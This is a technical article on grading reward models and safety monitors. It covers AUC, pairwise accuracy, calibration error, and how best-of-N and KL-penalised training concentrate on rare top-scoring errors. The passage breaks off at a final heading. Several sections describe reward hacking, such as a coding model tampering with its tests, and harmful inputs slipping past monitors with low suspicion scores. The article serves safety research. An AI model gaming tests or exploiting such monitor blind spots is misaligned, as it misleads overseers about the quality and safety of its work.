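# Evaluation metrics for reward models and monitors that reveal rare, high-confidence errors

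## Reward models, monitors and the numbers used to grade them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response to it and outputs one number, which is higher for better responses. A monitor also outputs one number, which is higher when there are stronger signs of harm, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a program that cheats its own tests. Developers of large language models use reward models to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses, and they use monitors to catch harm that training did not prevent. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy.

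Researchers usually summarize the mistakes of a reward model or monitor in one average, such as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A few bad responses with extremely high scores barely change that average, but they matter a great deal once someone optimizes against the score, because optimization favors the responses with the highest scores.

### Training a reward model from preferences

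Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. The usual training data are therefore pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the standard recipe. The developer takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons, converts two such scores into a probability:

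P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. If the chosen response leads by two points, the model gives it a 0.88 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected response's.

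The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4.8 means nothing without the scores of other responses. A wide gap between two scores corresponds to high confidence. For example, a lead of 4.4 points corresponds to a probability of about 99%.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which do extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

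The proxy reward is the score that the developer optimizes, and the true reward is the quality that the developer wants the score to measure. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines best-of-N as choosing the response with the highest proxy reward among N responses, and its value as the expected true reward of the chosen response. As N grows, the proxy reward of the chosen response rises on average, but its expected true reward is not guaranteed to rise.

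The other way is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this can push a policy into repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with:

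reward = r(prompt, response) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, one samples responses from the current policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows fastest when the policy favors responses that the starting model would almost never write. The weight λ sets how strict the penalty is. According to Lambert, most implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind.

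The same measure applies to best-of-N, which also shifts the distribution of responses that users see. The usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound on the divergence and not always its exact value. The bound grows slowly with N, from 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 10 to 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000.

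### What monitors do

Some monitors are language models instructed to judge a piece of text. Others are probes, small classifiers that take the policy's internal activations as input. The policy computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind that detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Such a probe outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system takes some protective action instead of answering as usual. The probe can err by flagging a harmless prompt (a false positive) or passing a harmful one (a false negative).

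Operators use monitors in three ways, one of which is to raise alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) considers monitors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. An alarm there may stop the run, escalate a request or call in a human. Each false alarm takes somebody's time or interrupts useful work, so the operator can tolerate only a limited number.

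A monitor can also act as a filter that automatically blocks prompts or responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's filters against attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The production version first runs a probe that needs little compute, then a group of classifiers that needs more. Its evaluation included the refusal rate on real traffic in the first week after deployment. Kramár and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, which relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and runs a full language model on the inputs in between. In one configuration, these were 8% of inputs. The combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. However, the language model never checks a harmful prompt that has a very low probe score.

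The third use is as a penalty in training. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model by reinforcement learning in a setting where it could pass by tampering with the tests. When they subtracted a monitor's score from the reward with a large weight, the share of cheating among passing solutions fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. That monitor read the model's activations, whereas one that read only the text stopped being reliable once it became part of the reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts its success during training.

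### Grading a scorer on ten responses

The standard metrics for reward models and monitors are easiest to understand through a small, made-up example. A reward model has scored ten responses to one prompt, and a careful check has found five good and five bad. For a reward model, "positive" means good. The last two columns give the rates when the threshold is set just below that row's score.

| Response | Score | Checked quality | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
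|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | bad | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.1 | good | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.7 | good | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 2.2 | good | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E | 1.6 | good | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| F | 0.9 | bad | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| G | 0.4 | good | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| H | −0.5 | bad | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| I | −1.2 | bad | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| J | −2.0 | bad | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Five responses, A to E, score above a threshold of 1.0, and all of them except A are good. Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of all positive items that score above the threshold, here 4/5 = 0.8. The false-positive rate is the share of all negative items that score above it, here 1/5 = 0.2. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, or 0.8. These terms come from medical testing. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* (Whiting, Sterne and colleagues, 2008) gives a typical example, a blood marker for pancreatic cancer with a sensitivity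 of 74% and a specificity of 90% at one cut-off.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the rates at every threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. For the ten responses, the curve starts at the bottom left and first moves right, because the highest score belongs to a bad response. It then climbs to 0.8 as the threshold drops past B, C, D and E, moves right at F, climbs to 1.0 at G, and stays level to the right-hand edge.

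The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) summarizes this staircase in one number. The strip from 0 to 0.2 on the horizontal axis has height zero and contributes nothing. The strip from 0.2 to 0.4 has height 0.8 and contributes 0.16. The rest has height 1.0 and contributes 0.60, so the AUC is 0.76. A random scorer gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every good response above every bad one gets 1.

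Counting pairs gives the same number, because AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item outscores a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Five good and five bad responses make 25 pairs. A wrongly outscores all five good responses, and F wrongly outscores G. That leaves 19 correct pairs, and 19/25 = 0.76. Jiang and colleagues grade their monitor this way on each programming problem separately, then average over problems. Pooling the problems would mean comparing some solutions across different problems, and a monitor could then gain credit merely for recognizing the problems that invite cheating.

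Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. It would equal AUC if a test used all 25 pairs above, but benchmarks normally use a limited set of pairs fixed in advance. With the five pairs B–A, C–F, D–H, E–I and G–J, the reward model gets four right, for an accuracy of 0.80. Its only error is on B–A, so its accuracy would have been 1.00 if the test had left out A.

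*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter variant. Most of its 1,865 test items have one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score. Guessing yields 25% on these items, compared with 50% on pairs. In the table, B passes this test against F, H and I but fails it against A, F and H.

### The overoptimization experiment of 2022

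Researchers had noticed for some years that optimizing a policy too far against a reward model could make the policy's responses worse. They had few careful measurements of the effect, because measuring it would take a great many human judgments at every stage of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score it defined as the true reward.

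The gold model then labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, using the gold model's preferences but not its scores. They then optimized policies against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores during optimization.

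The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then leveled off and fell. This pattern is what overoptimization means. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-N follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. This is a parabola. The gold score rises at a rate of α to begin with, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it began at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), fitted better.

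The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, where the formula's predictions held. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with a KL penalty than without one, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the training early. The researchers warned that this finding could depend on their settings.

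*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. To make the setting more realistic, the researchers flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels, since human annotators often agree only 60–75% of the time. Their proxies reached 60–75% accuracy on held-out pairs. In reinforcement learning runs with a single reward model, a KL penalty eliminated overoptimization only at a weight that substantially reduced performance.

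Because the gold model only approximates what people want, the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold labels but not the gap between those labels and people's actual preferences. Real overoptimization could therefore be worse than these curves suggest. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall, so something else must cause the fall. They attribute it to optimization moving the policy toward responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where features that used to go with quality no longer do. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where the extra length helps.

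### High-confidence errors

Response A in the table is the kind of error that does this damage. It is a bad response, but the reward model gave it the highest score of the ten. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between its score and that of G, a good response, implies 99% confidence that A is the better of the two. A high-confidence error by a reward model is therefore a false positive at the top of the score range.

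The effect of scoring A, a bad response, highest depends on N, the number of responses compared. One response picked at random from the ten is good half the time. The higher-scoring of two random responses is good 64% of the time, so selecting by reward helps. With five responses the figure falls back to 50%, and with all ten it is zero, because A always has the highest score. The error between F and G does almost no harm at any N.

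For a monitor used as a filter or a penalty, the high-confidence error is a harmful item that gets one of the lowest suspicion scores (a false negative). A filter lets such an item through at any threshold the operator could reasonably choose. A penalty subtracts almost nothing from the item's reward, so if the item also does well on the task, training produces more like it. This definition is equivalent to the one for reward models when the monitor's score enters the reward with a minus sign, because the lowest suspicion then gives the highest reward. For monitors that raise alarms, harmless items with very high suspicion scores are also a concern because they use up reviewers' time.

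Someone choosing a reward model or a monitor usually sees only summary figures. For the ten responses, these would be an AUC of 0.76 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.80. Both are averages over pairs, and neither would show that one of the misplaced responses is ranked first. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would hold up equally well under optimization, and found what they called weak evidence for this. If that is true in general, an ordinary average would be enough warning. If not, we need to know which metric, computed before running best-of-10, would have revealed the problem with A.

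## How AUC and pairwise accuracy average over the whole score range

The AUC of 0.76 for the ten responses reflects A's error, but A is only one of five bad responses, and AUC weights them equally wherever they fall in the ranking. In a test set of realistic size, each bad response has very little weight.

### AUC as mean sensitivity

The ten-response example reached its AUC in two ways, once as an area and once by counting pairs. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, a paper on the theory of ranking, has a short proof that the two always agree. Pick a negative item at random and set the threshold at its score. The item is equally likely to hold any rank among the negatives, so the false-positive rate at this threshold is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The sensitivity there is the share of positives that outscore the chosen item. Averaging that share over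 all negatives gives the mean sensitivity over all false-positive rates, and it also gives the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative:

AUC = ∫₀¹ sensitivity(x) dx = P(random positive outscores random negative)

where x is the false-positive rate.

In a finite test set, the integral becomes an average with one term for each negative item. None of the good responses outscores A, four-fifths outscore F, and all of them outscore H, I and J. The average is (0 + 0.8 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.76, as before. A's error lowers the AUC by 0.2 because there are only five bad responses. Among 1,000 bad responses, one that outscored every good response would lower the AUC by 0.001. Twenty bad responses that each outscored only the weakest 5% of good ones would lower it by the same amount, but best-of-N would hardly ever pick any of them.

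False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, and sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so this range contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC. A scorer that detected nothing below a 1% false-positive rate and everything from there on would have an AUC of 0.99. Gui and colleagues make a similar point about reward models. If two models behave identically except in the top share δ of their scores, their average-based metrics can differ only by an amount of order δ.

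AUC gives the other end of the curve just as little weight. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020) point out in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* that AUC is also the mean specificity over all sensitivities. The range above 99% sensitivity, where a filter must operate to catch nearly every harmful item, therefore contributes at most 0.01 to AUC.

AUC also doesn't measure how large an error is in points. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical practice, notes that AUC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Response A would lower AUC by the same 0.2 if it had scored 480 instead of 4.8. This makes no difference for best-of-N, where only the order determines which response is selected, but in reinforcement learning the size of the score matters too.

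### Three scorers with an AUC of 0.90

Two scorers can have the same average sensitivity and very different sensitivities at the threshold that someone uses. The effect is easy to calculate if the scores of positive items and those of negative items each follow a normal distribution. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the ROC curve for this case:

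sensitivity = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(false-positive rate))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the positives is a, and the standard deviation of the negatives divided by that of the positives is b.

The AUC follows from the pair definition. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score is itself normal, with a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. The probability that this difference is above zero is

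AUC = Φ(a/√(1 + b²))

An AUC of 0.90 requires a/√(1 + b²) to equal 1.28. Any value of b can satisfy this if a changes to match. The table compares b = 1, 2 and 0.5.

| b | a | AUC | Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate | Specificity at 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.90 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.90 | 4% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.90 | 61% | 4% |

We can check the row for b = 2 using Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, which gives 2.87 − 2 × 2.33 = −1.79 and a sensitivity of Φ(−1.79), just under 0.04. In the last column, the sensitivity is 0.99, so a + bΦ⁻¹(false-positive rate) must equal 2.33. The false-positive rate is therefore 39%, and the specificity is 61%.

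Suppose the scorer with b = 2 is a reward model. A threshold that passes 1% of bad responses passes only 4% of good ones. If good and bad responses are equally common, about one in five responses above that threshold is bad, compared with one in sixty for the scorer with b = 0.5. Among the top 0.2% of responses, half are bad, and at still higher thresholds bad responses outnumber good ones. The AUC stays at 0.90 because this scorer does slightly better than the others in the middle of the curve. At a false-positive rate of 20%, its sensitivity is 88%, against 83% for b = 1 and 84% for b = 0.5.

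The scorer with b = 0.5 would make a much better reward model but a very poor filter. In a filter, the positive items are the harmful ones, and this scorer spreads their scores so widely that some are among the lowest. To catch 99% of harmful items, an operator would have to block 96% of harmless traffic, compared with 39% for the scorer with b = 2. Scorers with equal AUCs can therefore fail in opposite ways, and which failure matters depends on how the operator uses the scores.

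*Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating radiologists' ratings of scans, allows values of b from 0.01 to 4. Values outside this range produce curves that dip noticeably below the chance line in one corner, and the paper cites earlier work that found no such dips in curves fitted to reliable medical data. This is some reassurance that differences in spread large enough to cause these dips are unrealistic, but the evidence comes from diagnostic tests, which nobody optimizes against.

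For reward models, the evidence is mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on making best-of-N more cautious, describes a wrong answer to a mathematics question that scored higher than 99.8% of all responses. The answer was long and full of reasoning steps, and it broke the formatting rules. Gui and colleagues ran a simulation in which the scores of poor responses were noisier than those of good ones, much as with b = 2. One simulated reward model had a ranking accuracy of 0.828, but the quality of the chosen response declined once N exceeded 32. On real responses, they found that failures at the top of the range were rare and occurred only in code generation.

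### Pairwise accuracy and the choice of pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the same kind of average, since over all good-bad pairs it equals the AUC. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI systems that review scientific papers, relies on this equality. It compares every paper in a low-quality group with every paper in a high-quality group and counts how often the weaker paper gets more critical comments. The paper notes that this measure is robust to outliers, unlike the difference between the two groups' means. This robustness helps when a few papers with very long reviews would distort the result, but it is a drawback when evaluating a reward model, because the outliers may be the responses that optimization finds.

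Pairwise accuracy can be close to the AUC even with a small sample of pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model and automatically checked whether each was correct. They then drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and measured how often a reward model scored the correct one higher. They also rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 and computed an AUC. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, had an average accuracy of 0.69 and an average AUC of 0.682 over five subjects. The two averages differ by at most about 0.02 for all ten scorers with both figures listed.

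Unlike AUC over all pairs, pairwise accuracy depends on how the pairs are chosen. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy only with respect to a distribution of pairs. Accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if the benchmark's responses differ much from those the policy writes during training.

Even pairs drawn at random from the policy would barely test the top of the score range. The chance that a random pair includes at least one response from the top 1% of scores is about 2%, and the chance that both do is one in 10,000. A benchmark of 3,000 such pairs would contain about 60 with one top response and probably none with two. A reward model that got all 60 wrong would lose only two percentage points of accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chasing the Tail* that sampling more top responses from the starting model is extremely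 inefficient, since they are rare there by definition. Their method takes responses from stronger models instead.

Benchmark designers mostly choose pairs for other reasons. *RightDiff* (2026), which trains reward models that write out their judgments, still uses two benchmarks of this type. RewardBench has close to 3,000 pairs of a preferred and an inferior response, taken from real conversations and training data. RM-Bench inserts a deliberate error into a strong response and pairs it with a weaker response restyled to look more polished, so a reward model that judges by style will fail. This is a demanding test of one known weakness, but it covers only errors that the designers thought of, and nothing ensures that either response scores near the top. Frick and colleagues similarly object that artificial errors bias what errors look like and how they arise, and their own pairs contain only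 errors that language models made unprompted.

Harder formats shift the weight toward the top, but not by much. In RewardBench 2, the correct response must usually outscore three incorrect ones. The earlier argument about thresholds works here as well, with the threshold at the highest of the three incorrect scores. If the responses are independent draws, the expected accuracy is

∫₀¹ 3(1 − x)² · sensitivity(x) dx

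The factor 3(1 − x)² gives the lowest false-positive rates three times their usual weight, so the range below 1% can now contribute up to 0.03 to the score. On this test, the three scorers with an AUC of 0.90 would get about 78% for b = 1, 75% for b = 2 and 83% for b = 0.5. The scorers are now in the right order for a reward model, but the 8-point gap between the best and the worst greatly understates the difference in their sensitivities at a 1% false-positive rate, which are 61% and 4%.

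Malik and colleagues also include a subset of prompts with several correct answers, where the size of the scores matters. A reward model does well on this subset if the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average over six subject areas, including this subset.

### AUC and best-of-2

There is one kind of selection for which AUC is exactly the right measure. Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and the reward model picks the better of two independent responses. Both are correct with probability p², and then the choice doesn't matter. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and then no choice can help. With probability 2p(1 − p) there is one of each, and the reward model picks the correct one with a probability equal to its AUC on that prompt. Therefore

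P(best-of-2 is correct) = p² + 2p(1 − p) · AUC

With p = 0.5 and an AUC of 0.90, best-of-2 is correct 70% of the time, whether b is 1, 2 or 0.5. The 64% for the ten responses is calculated the same way, except that the same response can't be drawn twice. Of the 45 pairs, 10 contain two good responses and 25 contain one good and one bad. The reward model orders 19 of those 25 correctly, so best-of-2 is correct for (10 + 19)/45, or 64%, of the pairs.

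Subtracting p gives the improvement over a single response, p(1 − p)(2 · AUC − 1). This is positive whenever the AUC is above 0.5, a condition that *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) also derives. For a given AUC, the improvement is largest on prompts that the policy gets right half the time. Ranking well therefore helps more on prompts of medium difficulty than on very easy or very hard ones, so an AUC averaged over many prompts does not fully determine the average success of best-of-2.

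Best-of-2 is the weakest form of best-of-N selection. Only about 2% of its winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a failure confined to that range hardly affects it. Yano and colleagues show that as N grows, the outcome depends less on how the reward model orders an average pair and more on whether correct or incorrect responses get the highest scores, which the AUC does not show.

### Expected calibration error

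AUC and pairwise accuracy use only the order of scores. Expected calibration error instead tests whether stated confidence matches actual success. For a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula supplies the confidence: a lead of 4.4 points means 99%, so about 99% of the pairs with such a lead should turn out to be in the right order. To compute the error, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for example from 0.9 to 1.0. In each bin, one takes the absolute difference between the mean confidence and the share of correct predictions. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses the standard definition, which is the weighted average of these differences:

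expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/n) · |mean confidence in bin k − accuracy in bin k|

where nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k and n is the total.

This measure uses confidence directly, but it can still hide rare high-confidence errors because its weights, nₖ/n, also favor the bins with the most pairs. For example, suppose that 9,950 of 10,000 pairs lie in bins where confidence and accuracy differ by 0.01. The other 50 share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of only 0.20. The difference in that bin is 0.79, but it adds only 0.004 to the total, which comes to 0.014. A reward model whose confidence and accuracy differed by 0.014 in every bin would get the same result.

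Mixing easy pairs into a bin can hide even more of the reward model's overconfidence. If the top bin also held 950 easy pairs that the model got right with the same confidence, the bin's accuracy would rise to 0.96, and the difference between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 0.79 to 0.03.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* also computes a version of the metric on only the answers that best-of-N selects. This version uses the same formula but takes its data from the part of the score range that selection reaches, so the choice of data matters at least as much as the choice of formula. The ordinary version may still give some warning of overoptimization, but that has to be tested empirically.

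### The case for AUC

AUC is still widely used, partly because it needs no threshold. Developers who publish a monitor often cannot know how many false alarms its operators will tolerate, and a figure for one threshold may be useless at another. AUC also depends only on the order of scores, so it can be used to compare scorers whose scales are unrelated.

AUC does not depend on prevalence, the share of items that are positive, because sensitivity is calculated only from the positives and the false-positive rate only from the negatives. A developer can therefore test a monitor on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts even if harmful ones are very rare in real traffic. The items in each class must still resemble those the monitor will be used on.

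AUC's greatest advantage is statistical stability, since every item in the test set contributes. Parodi, Verda and colleagues (2022), in *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, compared two genes as markers of ovarian cancer, using 30 malignant and 23 normal tissue samples. The genes' AUCs were 0.625 and 0.839, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027). When the researchers compared only specificities above 80%, using partial AUC (the area under that part of the curve), the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.141). That part of the curve depends on fewer than five of the normal samples. In a test with 1,000 harmless prompts, the part of the curve below a 1% false-positive rate depends on the ten that score highest.

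Parodi and colleagues also show that it is safe to rely on AUC alone when the scores of positives and negatives are normally distributed with equal spread (b = 1), because the AUC then determines the entire ROC curve. A scorer with a higher AUC has higher sensitivity at every false-positive rate, so comparing whole AUCs can replace comparing partial ones and has more statistical power. They therefore recommend testing the shape of the curve first.

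In another of their datasets, which compared two markers for a cancer of the lung's lining, one curve was clearly lopsided. Comparing the curves only at high specificities gave much stronger evidence of a difference (p < 0.001) than comparing whole AUCs (p = 0.043). A shape test like this would distinguish b = 2 from b = 1, because the difference in spread affects all the scores. It would probably miss a single bad response that outscored every good one in an otherwise regular set of 1,000, because moving one item hardly changes the shape of the curve.

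## How selection and training concentrate on the highest scores

A bad response at the top of the ranking does more harm the more often optimization selects it. Under best-of-N, the frequency of selection depends only on N and the response's rank, and a similar formula applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

### Best-of-N as a weighted average

A response's quantile u is the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. If no two scores are equal, a randomly drawn response is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. Q(u) is the mean true reward of responses at quantile u. On problems with right and wrong answers, Q(u) is the share of those responses that are correct.

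A response at quantile u wins best-of-N if the other N − 1 responses all score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N responses could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1). Averaging Q(u) with these weights gives the expected true reward of the chosen response:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Gui and colleagues, who credit the formula to earlier work, build their analysis of best-of-N on it. It requires only that the responses are independent draws and that ties are absent. At N = 1 all quantiles have the same weight, and V(1) is the policy's average true reward. As N grows, the weight moves to the top of the range. This table gives the share of winners that come from the highest-scoring 10%, 1% and 0.1% of responses:

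| N | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one additional response:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

A new response changes the outcome only if it scores higher than the best so far, and the gain or loss is the change in Q between their two quantiles. The weight u^N(1 − u) is the probability that the best so far lies below u and the new response above it. This weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is about 0.985 for N = 64, so whether a 65th response helps depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 98.5th percentile.

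Best-of-N can therefore get worse with larger N only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) either does the same or falls from the start. In that case, a developer can stop at the first N where adding another response doesn't help, because adding more won't help either. As N grows without limit, V(N) approaches the value of Q at the top of the range, however well the reward model performs at lower scores.

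### When a defect at the top becomes visible

Suppose two reward models have the same Q except in the top share δ of responses. They can give different results only when the winner comes from that share, so

|V(N) − V′(N)| ≤ (r_max − r_min) · (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible true rewards. The last factor is about 10% at N = 0.1/δ, 63% at N = 1/δ and almost 100% at N = 10/δ. A defect in the top 0.1% of responses thus has little effect up to N = 100 and determines nearly everything at N = 10,000. The bound is also tight, since a defect that lowers Q by the same amount throughout the top share produces exactly this difference.

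An artificial example shows how little warning the AUC can give of high-scoring errors. Suppose half of a policy's responses are incorrect and the reward model's AUC is 0.90. Then a random 1% of the incorrect responses, or 0.5% of all responses, acquire some feature that gives them the highest scores of all. We call these responses exploits.

Correct responses outscored the exploits in 90% of pairs before the change and in none after it, so the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891. Best-of-2 accuracy falls only from 70% to 69.6%. However, best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995^N, or 27% at N = 64, 72% at N = 256 and 99% at N = 1,024.

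If the other scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the chosen response is correct about 90% of the time at both N = 8 and N = 16, but only 72% at N = 64 and 28% at N = 256. A reward model with the same AUC of 0.891 and no exploits would choose a correct response about 99% of the time at N = 64. A developer who tested only up to N = 16 would see a large improvement over the 50% success rate of single responses and little sign of the decline at larger N.

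If a reward model's results improve with N up to the largest N tested, that does not guarantee good results at larger N, however thoroughly the developer tests the smaller values. Gui and colleagues prove that for any reward model and any K, there is a second reward model whose results are arbitrarily close to the first's for every N up to K, but which eventually does no better than random selection as N grows.

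### Exponential weights under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has its own weighting. Let β be the weight of the penalty, written λ earlier. The policy that maximizes the mean proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π(response) ∝ π₀(response) · e^(r/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and r the proxy reward. Training only approximates this optimum. In the formula, a lead of one point multiplies a response's relative probability by e^(1/β), so a weaker penalty favors high scores more strongly.

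In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues use this formula to ask where in the score range errors do the most damage. Their theorem makes two assumptions. The true reward of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy reward is a function of the true reward that has the same even distribution. The reward model therefore hands out the right set of scores but may give them to the wrong responses. Under these assumptions, the mean true reward after training is

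∫₀¹ Q(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

where Q(u) is the true reward of a response with proxy reward u. The KL divergence depends only on β, so different patterns of error can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy.

At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries about 63% of the weight and the top hundredth about 10%, with a KL divergence of 1.3 nats. At β = 0.01, the top hundredth carries 63%. Best-of-10 is similar to β = 0.1, with 65% of its weight in the top tenth and a divergence of 1.4 nats.

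Zhang and colleagues compare a reward model that reverses the order of the best c% of responses ("top c% wrong") with one that reverses the order of the worst c%. We can work out the results for c = 50. Both reward models order 75% of random pairs correctly, because each fails only on pairs that lie entirely within its reversed half. The mean true reward equals the win rate, the probability that a response from the trained policy beats one from the starting policy. At a penalty of β = 0.1, the win rate is about 60% if the top half is reversed and about 90% if the bottom half is, the same as with a perfect reward model. With the top half reversed, the win rate peaks at about 63% under a stronger penalty and falls back toward 50% as the penalty weakens.

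Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the size of the error. Errors among the best responses may do little harm at small KL divergence but cause a collapse at larger divergence. A reward model that ranks the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the best possible win rate, even if it misjudges the rest. They conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors at high rewards. The damage still depends on how bad the misplaced responses are. If only the top 10% are reversed, for example, the win rate cannot fall below 90% in the limit, because the responses that wrongly score highest are still better than 90% of the others.

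The theorem also assumes that all scores lie between 0 and 1, which rules out outlying scores and so leaves out one danger of reinforcement learning. In practice, a reward model's scores have no such limits, and the factor e^(r/β) depends on their size. At β = 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points multiplies a response's relative probability by about a million. The optimal policy would produce such a response regularly even if the starting policy produced it once in a million attempts, whereas best-of-N would need about a million samples to find it. A training run may still never produce the response, since training uses only responses that the policy generates.

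The same arithmetic applies to a monitor whose suspicion score, between 0 and 1, acts as a penalty. At β = 0.1, a harmful response with a score of 0.1 gets about 3,000 times the weight of an equally rewarded one with a score of 0.9.

### Which errors make quality fall

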